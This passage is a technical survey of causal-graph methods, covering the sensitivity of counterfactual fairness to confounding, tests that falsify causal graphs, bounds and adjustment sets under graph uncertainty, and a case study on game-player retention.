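Machine-learning researchers have used the same approach to test a fairness constraint. Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a prediction is *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Changing the group also changes everything that the group affects. With A for the group, X for the person's other features and Ŷ for the prediction, the condition is

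P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a)

where the subscript A←a′ means that the person's group had been a′.

Only a causal graph can show what else would have been different, so the guarantee depends on the graph. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, worked out how far it weakens when the graph omits a hidden common cause. In their main example, a model predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and their admission test scores. The graph has arrows from race to both and from earlier grades to test scores. The procedure has five steps:

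1. Predict earlier grades from race, and test scores from race and earlier grades. Keep only the errors, which the graph treats as unaffected by race, and train the fair predictor on those.
2. Fit a second model with the same arrows, but let the two errors correlate by an amount p. The correlation stands for a hidden common cause of earlier grades and test scores.
3. Use the second model to calculate what each student's earlier grades and test score would have been if the student's race had been different.
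4. Run the original predictor on these altered students. The average squared change in its predictions is the *counterfactual unfairness*, which is zero if the original graph was right.
5. Repeat for other values of p, and ask experts how large a p is plausible.

With more than two features, there are many correlations to choose, so an optimizer searches for the combination that causes the most unfairness, with no correlation larger than a limit p_max. Setting them all to the limit isn't always possible, because the correlations in some combinations contradict one another.

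On the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, stayed nearly flat between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. The curve had a similar shape in a second test, where the task was to predict the health of British health-service staff from their satisfaction with their job, their manager and the organization. In both tests, the fair predictor scored better than ordinary predictors with or without race as an input, at every level of confounding. But the comparison was uneven, because Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from those of the fair one, not by how much they changed when race changed.

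The results are also less reassuring than they seem, because this particular violation barely affects the fair predictor. In a linear version of the law school model where both errors have variance 1 and correlation p, the error in test scores equals p times the error in earlier grades, plus an unrelated remainder. The regression in step 1 attributes the shared part to earlier grades, leaving only the remainder. Changing a student's race affects neither the error in grades nor the remainder, so the prediction stays the same whatever p is.

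The same reasoning applies to the polynomial models that Kilbertus and colleagues used, except for the distortion from regularization, which penalizes large weights. Much of the unfairness they measured may come from that penalty and from numerical error. They suspect that a slight misspecification caused the first rise in unfairness and that numerical instability caused the last.

A missing arrow from race is more dangerous. Suppose students are split evenly between two groups, and group membership shifts earlier grades by 1 and directly shifts test scores by b. If the designers leave out that direct arrow, they predict test scores from earlier grades alone. The error they feed to the predictor then changes by 0.8b when a student's group changes. Earlier grades account for the other 0.2b because they carry information about the group. If the predictor gives this error a weight of 0.5, the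 prediction changes by 0.4b. Someone who tolerates a difference of 0.1 can accept the graph only if b is below 0.25.

### The strength of a forbidden arrow

In a network constrained to follow a causal graph, the most natural sensitivity parameter is the strength of an arrow that the graph leaves out. A model without the arrow from smoking to bronchitis gives everyone a 45% chance of bronchitis, so it predicts "no" for everyone. If the true rate is s percentage points higher among smokers than non-smokers, and half the people smoke, then the rate among smokers is (45 + s/2)%. This exceeds 50% when s is more than 10. The true difference is 30 points, so "no" is the wrong prediction for smokers.

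Designers could do the same with a neural network by letting the forbidden input change a prediction by at most s while the other inputs stay fixed, and retraining the network as they raise s until a decision they care about changes. They could then compare that s with the effects of permitted inputs, as Cinelli and Hazlett do with sex. The comparison would need similar care, because a missing arrow can distort the effects the network learns for the permitted inputs.

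The limit has to apply to the effect on the output, not to an attention weight or the size of an internal signal. In the mole example, changing a score by only 0.1 was enough to pass information about the border to the decision layer. The weight λ of a soft constraint can't replace s either, because it sets the penalty for a violation and doesn't cap its size. The same λ can allow a large violation where the data strongly favor one and almost none elsewhere.

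When both variables are in the data, designers can estimate the association they plan to forbid. They need sensitivity analysis for what they can't estimate from the data, such as the effect of a hidden confounder, or an arrow that might be stronger in the population where they will use the model. A hidden confounder isn't one of the model's inputs, so they can't unmask it. They would have to simulate one of a chosen strength or let errors correlate, as Kilbertus and colleagues did.

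Researchers have tried parts of this on a small scale. Kilbertus and colleagues tested regressions with two or three features besides race, and *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) presents the same tools on the same two datasets. The experiments that damaged the graphs of neural networks mostly varied the number of wrong arrows, not the strength of the missing ones. They measured the average loss of accuracy, so a designer can't use the results to work out how strong a forbidden arrow would have to be to reverse a particular decision.

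## Can a wrong graph be detected, and can a model hedge against it?

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst doubts one part of a graph and trusts the rest. Readers of published graphs rarely have much reason for that trust, because researchers seldom explain where their arrows came from or check them against data.

### How people draw their graphs

Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, reviewed 234 health studies that reported using causal graphs. Of these, 144 (62%) made a graph available. The graphs had a median of 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables form 66 pairs, so a graph of that size rules out a direct effect in 37 of them. Only eight of the 144 studies cited evidence for any of their arrows, and none of the 234 reported checking a graph against the data.

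Standards aren't much higher in the most prestigious journals. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from four of them. The researchers gave no basis for the arrows in 70% of the graphs and reported consulting experts for only 15%. In 54% of cases, they controlled for different variables than their own graph called for. Some left out a confounder, usually because of missing data, and others added variables the graph gave no reason to control for. Deng and Du didn't measure how much this changed the results, but it means even a perfect graph wouldn't have guaranteed a correct analysis.

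Experts may also disagree with one another. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) describes a study in which 20 participants read descriptions of everything in the full Asia network and judged, pair by pair, how the variables affect each other. They broadly agreed about some pairs and disagreed about others, even though the network has only eight arrows.

The way researchers question experts may matter too, but *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* found little information on how to question them. *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation* compared several strategies, and the best graphs came from asking experts what predicts the outcome. Adding variables that predict only the exposure worsened control of bias, as expected from Pearl's warning about instruments.

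### Testing a graph against data

A graph's missing arrows imply independences, which data can contradict. In the four-variable breathlessness graph, smoking should add nothing to a prediction of breathlessness that already uses both diseases. In general, given its parents, each variable should be independent of all other variables except its descendants.

The difficulty is deciding how many failed tests to tolerate. Even the right graph will fail some. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% can have a much higher rate when it has to hold several variables fixed, and real data often contain confounding that nobody drew. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, therefore use random graphs as the standard of comparison:

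1. List the independences that the graph implies, test each one and count the failures.
2. Shuffle the names of the variables at random while leaving the arrows in place, and count the failures of the shuffled graph. Repeat this many times.
3. Calculate the share of shuffled graphs that fail no more tests than the original. This share is the p-value.
4. Calculate the share of shuffled graphs that are Markov equivalent to the original. If it is above 5%, too many random graphs imply the same independences for the test to be informative.

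A shuffled graph implies the same number of independences as the original, with the same number of variables held fixed in each, so unreliable tests should affect both about equally. If the p-value is above 5%, the graph doesn't fit the data significantly better than shuffled graphs do, and Eulig and colleagues count it as falsified. If the p-value is lower, the graph passes the test, but this doesn't prove it right.

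They tried the test on three datasets for which researchers already had a generally accepted graph or a good working guess.

| Data | Variables | Independence tests failed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human immune cells | 11 | 8% | 0.03 |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Response times in a cloud service | 39 | 22% | 0.00 |

An analyst who expected only 5% of the tests to fail would have rejected all three graphs, but all three did well compared with shuffled graphs.

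Eulig and colleagues then damaged the graphs by removing, reversing and adding arrows. On all three datasets, the test on average rejected graphs with at least half as many errors as true arrows. For the proteins, that means about ten errors in a graph of 19 arrows. A graph with one or two errors can easily pass, yet a single reversed arrow can ruin an estimate. The researchers acknowledge that beating random graphs may seem easy, but they point out that many graphs fail to do so. Of three algorithms that inferred graphs from the protein data, two produced graphs that were not significantly better than random.

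The test takes little time compared with drawing a graph. With 200 variables and 100 shuffles, it took just under an hour.

### What independence tests miss

No test of this kind can distinguish between Markov equivalent graphs, such as the two graphs of chess and maths ability. Such a test may also be inconclusive for a small graph that has no Markov equivalent. Shuffling the names in the breathlessness graph gives 12 different graphs, and only the original implies the right independences. A random shuffle therefore has a 1 in 12 chance, or 8%, of doing as well as the original. This is above the 5% limit, so the permutation test is inconclusive for this graph with any number of patients.

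A complete graph, which has an arrow between every two variables, implies no independences, so testing for independences can't refute it. Drawing more arrows when in doubt therefore makes a graph less likely to be wrong and harder to refute. Few researchers draw every possible arrow, and Tennant and colleagues found only four complete graphs among the 144.

A wrong graph can also go undetected because the sample is too small. A standard test would need about 95 rows, in the same proportions as the sixteen-row dataset, to reject the false chain. For an 80% chance of detecting the error in a random sample, an analyst would need about 150 rows.

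A graph can fail an independence test because it omits a confounder, even if every arrow in it is right. But the hidden confounder that analysts usually fear most, one that affects both the treatment and the outcome, may not make any test fail. The graph normally has an arrow from treatment to outcome already, so it doesn't imply an independence between them that could be tested.

An experiment can settle some of these questions. If researchers assigned half of all children at random to play chess, the two chess graphs would predict different results. Without an experiment, people can still avoid relying on one graph. For prediction alone, an unrestricted branch such as a concept model's side channel can make up for a wrong graph, but estimating an effect requires a different kind of hedge.

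### Bounds over all the graphs that remain possible

*Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (Padh, Li and colleagues, 2025) asks people only which arrows they are sure are present or absent. Its method then searches for the smallest and largest effects that any graph consistent with their answers would give.

Their illustration has four variables, which could be income, exercise, fitness and health. The analyst is sure that income affects health and that exercise affects health through fitness, with no direct arrow from exercise to health or income. The analyst doesn't know whether income affects exercise (two options), or whether income affects fitness, fitness affects income, or neither (three options). One of the six combinations contains a loop (income → exercise → fitness → income), which leaves five graphs.

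Controlling for the parents of exercise is enough to estimate the effect of exercise on health. Income is a parent of exercise in two of the graphs, and exercise has no parents in the other three, so the five graphs give only two answers. If the estimate were 0.25 when controlling for income and 0.40 otherwise, those would be the bounds on the effect.

As the number of uncertain arrows grows, there are soon too many graphs to check one by one. Padh and colleagues give each uncertain arrow an adjustable weight, use the weights to generate a definite graph, and estimate the effect under that graph. They adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the estimated effect as small as possible, then repeat the search to make it as large as possible. One version penalizes loops, and another generates only graphs without them. The running time hardly grew with the number of possible graphs.

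In simulations, the bounds contained the true effect at least 97% of the time, but they were on average more than twice as wide as necessary, partly because the researchers widened them to allow for sampling error.

The researchers also used data on 747 children from a study of home visits to babies with low birth weight. They simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effect. They ran a discovery algorithm on several orderings of the variables instead of asking experts about the arrows, and treated an arrow's presence or absence as certain only if every run agreed. The bounds on the effect were 2.4 and 7.2, and the true effect was 4.7. An analyst would conclude that the visits probably helped, but the largest plausible benefit is three times the smallest. Each bound also had a standard deviation of about 2 across resampled datasets, so even the sign of the effect isn't completely certain.

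The method assumes there are no hidden confounders, so it searches only graphs without them. It may also miss the most extreme graph, which would make the bounds too narrow. If the analyst can't rule out that the outcome affects the treatment, the range has to include zero to reflect that uncertainty.

### Controls that work under several graphs

The same set of controls may be valid under several different causal graphs. Two papers from November 2025 look for sets of controls that don't require every arrow in the graph to be correct.

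In *Model-oriented graph distances via partially ordered sets*, Taeb, Guo and Henckel (2025) start from one graph and add links it may have missed, including hidden common causes. In their example, all the confounding between treatment and outcome runs through two covariates in turn, so controlling for either one is enough. Suppose wealth affects both education and who gets a treatment, and education affects the outcome. If wealth also affects the outcome directly, controlling for education alone no longer removes all the confounding, but controlling for both still does.

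Taeb and colleagues found that controlling for both covariates works in every enlarged graph where controlling for just one of them works. It also works in some graphs with up to five added links. No choice of covariates would work if a hidden variable caused both the treatment and the outcome. The analysis requires knowing that both covariates come before the treatment, and the number of graphs to check can double with each link that might be missing.

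Hu and van der Pas (2025), in *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs*, assume that the analyst knows which variables have an arrow between them but not which way the arrows point. Their algorithm repeatedly moves one variable to a new place in the causal order, which can reverse some of its arrows, and favors graphs that fit the data well. It then scores each set of controls A by

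P(A is valid) = Σ_G 1[A is valid in G] × P(G | data)

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The score is the probability, given the data, that the true graph is one in which controlling for A gives the right effect.

They simulated systems of 6 to 20 variables with 100 rows of data each, and compared the method with taking the controls from a single graph that a standard algorithm inferred.

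| What the methods knew about the connections | Valid controls, highest score | Valid controls, single graph |
|---|---|---|
| The true connections | 66–81% | 41–52% |
| Connections inferred from the data | 60–72% | 47–55% |

The improvement is large, but even with the true connections, the chosen controls were wrong about a fifth to a third of the time.

More data doesn't always help in choosing what to control for. Suppose a treatment comes before an outcome, and a third variable, Z, is linked to both. Z could be a confounder, a mediator or a collider, and the three graphs are Markov equivalent. Controlling for nothing gives the right total effect in two of the three, so if the graphs are equally probable, that choice has the highest score, two thirds, even though it is wrong if Z is a confounder. Hu and van der Pas prove that with unlimited data and the right connections, a set of control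 variables whose score reaches 1 is valid, but their proof assumes that the equivalent graphs share a valid set, which these three don't.

### Weighting each constraint by its credibility

A soft constraint usually gives every belief about the graph the same weight, λ, so a wrong belief influences the model as much as a right one. *Robust Causal Discovery under Imperfect Structural Constraints* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the data to judge each belief separately.

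For each variable, Wang and colleagues fit a preliminary model that predicts it from its human-proposed parents. They also treat forbidden arrows as proposed ones at this stage, in case the data support them. If a proposed parent contributes little to the prediction, the penalty discourages that arrow in the final graph. During training, the optimizer adjusts the balance between fitting the data and following the reweighted beliefs, instead of using a fixed λ. They report that this was more robust to flawed constraints than existing methods.

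The method provably finds the true graph with unlimited data, but only if each false parent on the list is irrelevant once the true parents on the list are known, and any true parent missing from the list is independent of those on it. Suppose somebody lists smoking and lung cancer as the parents of breathlessness and forgets bronchitis. More smokers than non-smokers have bronchitis, so among people without lung cancer, 52% of smokers are breathless, compared with 31% of non-smokers. This makes the false arrow from smoking to breathlessness look credible.

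A reversed arrow also breaks the condition, because an effect helps predict its cause whatever else the model holds fixed. It would pass the preliminary model's check, and only the data-fitting part of the method could correct it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that checking the condition requires fairly accurate knowledge of the true graph. They also note that people need prior knowledge most when data are scarce, which is when the guarantee is weakest.

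### Averaging over graphs

An analyst can also estimate the effect under each plausible graph and average the results. The two chess graphs predict effects of 0 and 80 percentage points, so their equally weighted average is 40, which is wrong under both. This average may be a reasonable basis for a single bet, but anyone who sees only the average will miss how far apart the two estimates are.

Other researchers average the graphs themselves, keeping the arrows that appear in enough of them. *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus* combined the output of 20 algorithms on 1,808 samples and dropped arrows that appeared in fewer than four graphs. The combined graph has 75 arrows among 62 variables, and an arrow could be included even if 16 of the algorithms hadn't found it. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), raising the cut-off made the remaining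 arrows more reliable but lost more of the true ones. Since a missing arrow usually does more harm than an extra one, a higher cut-off may lead to worse estimates.

Combining arrows by majority vote can produce a loop, in which case the result isn't a causal graph. Suppose three algorithms return A → B → C, B → C → A and C → A → B. Each of the arrows A → B, B → C and C → A appears in two of the three graphs, so the vote keeps all three, and they form a loop.

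### One game, two sets of constraints

Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery in Interactive Telemetry*, studied whether players of an online role-playing game are more likely to return the next day if they fight other players on their first day. Among 1,280 paying players, 89% of those who fought other players returned, compared with 65% of the rest. But keen players may be more likely both to fight and to return. Those who fought other players had also played more sessions, won or lost more battles against the computer, and more often connected a cryptocurrency wallet to the game.

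The researchers ran three discovery algorithms with seven settings each, under several sets of human constraints. The weakest set only ruled out effects of returning the next day on anything earlier. Under that set, ten of the 21 runs gave an answer, but in all ten graphs nothing affected early fighting, so the answer was just the raw difference. Under the main set, controlling for the wallet was enough in all 21 runs, and doing so gave an estimated effect of 0.139, or about 14 percentage points, among the 1,170 players who had comparable players in the other group.

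The runs agreed because they shared a mistake. Their graphs treated battles against the computer and the number of sessions as effects of early fighting, and so left them out of the controls. But the researchers had counted both *before* each player's first fight with another player. The main constraints didn't forbid those backward arrows. A stricter set did, and its graphs made the wallet, the battles and the sessions all parents of early fighting. (These graphs left the direction of another arrow open, so the automatic procedure rejected them, and Dang and colleagues calculated the estimate separately.)

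| Variables controlled for | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.194 | not reported |
| Wallet (main constraints) | 0.139 | 0.081 to 0.198 |
| Wallet and battles | 0.075 | −0.009 to 0.158 |
| Wallet, battles and sessions (stricter constraints) | 0.043 | −0.047 to 0.133 |
| All four variables measured beforehand | 0.056 | −0.033 to 0.144 |

Dang and colleagues keep 0.139 as their main estimate and stress that it depends on the constraints. The smaller estimate, 0.043, is the better guide, since they agree that the arrows behind 0.139 contradict how they collected the data. On the smaller estimate, the effect may well be zero, and a company that had built new features because of the 0.139 figure might have wasted its money.

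Hedging would have helped only partly. Bounds covering both sets of constraints would run from 0.043 to 0.139 before allowing for sampling error. That range reflects the uncertainty about which set is right, but it may not settle whether the features are worth building. No set of controls works under both, because battles and sessions are confounders in one and effects of the treatment in the other. The way to decide between the two sets of constraints is to find out when each variable was measured.

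The estimate of 0.139 had also passed the usual checks. It dropped to about zero when the researchers randomly shuffled which players had fought, as it should, and it stayed positive in random subsamples. To test these checks, Dang and colleagues simulated data with a hidden confounder and a true effect of about 10 percentage points. About 97% of the runs passed both checks and a third check based on the E-value, but the estimate in every one of those runs was off by more than 5 points. The average error was about 14 points. Increasing the sample from 500 players to 5,000 raised the share of runs that passed from 76% to 98%, but the average error stayed about the same.
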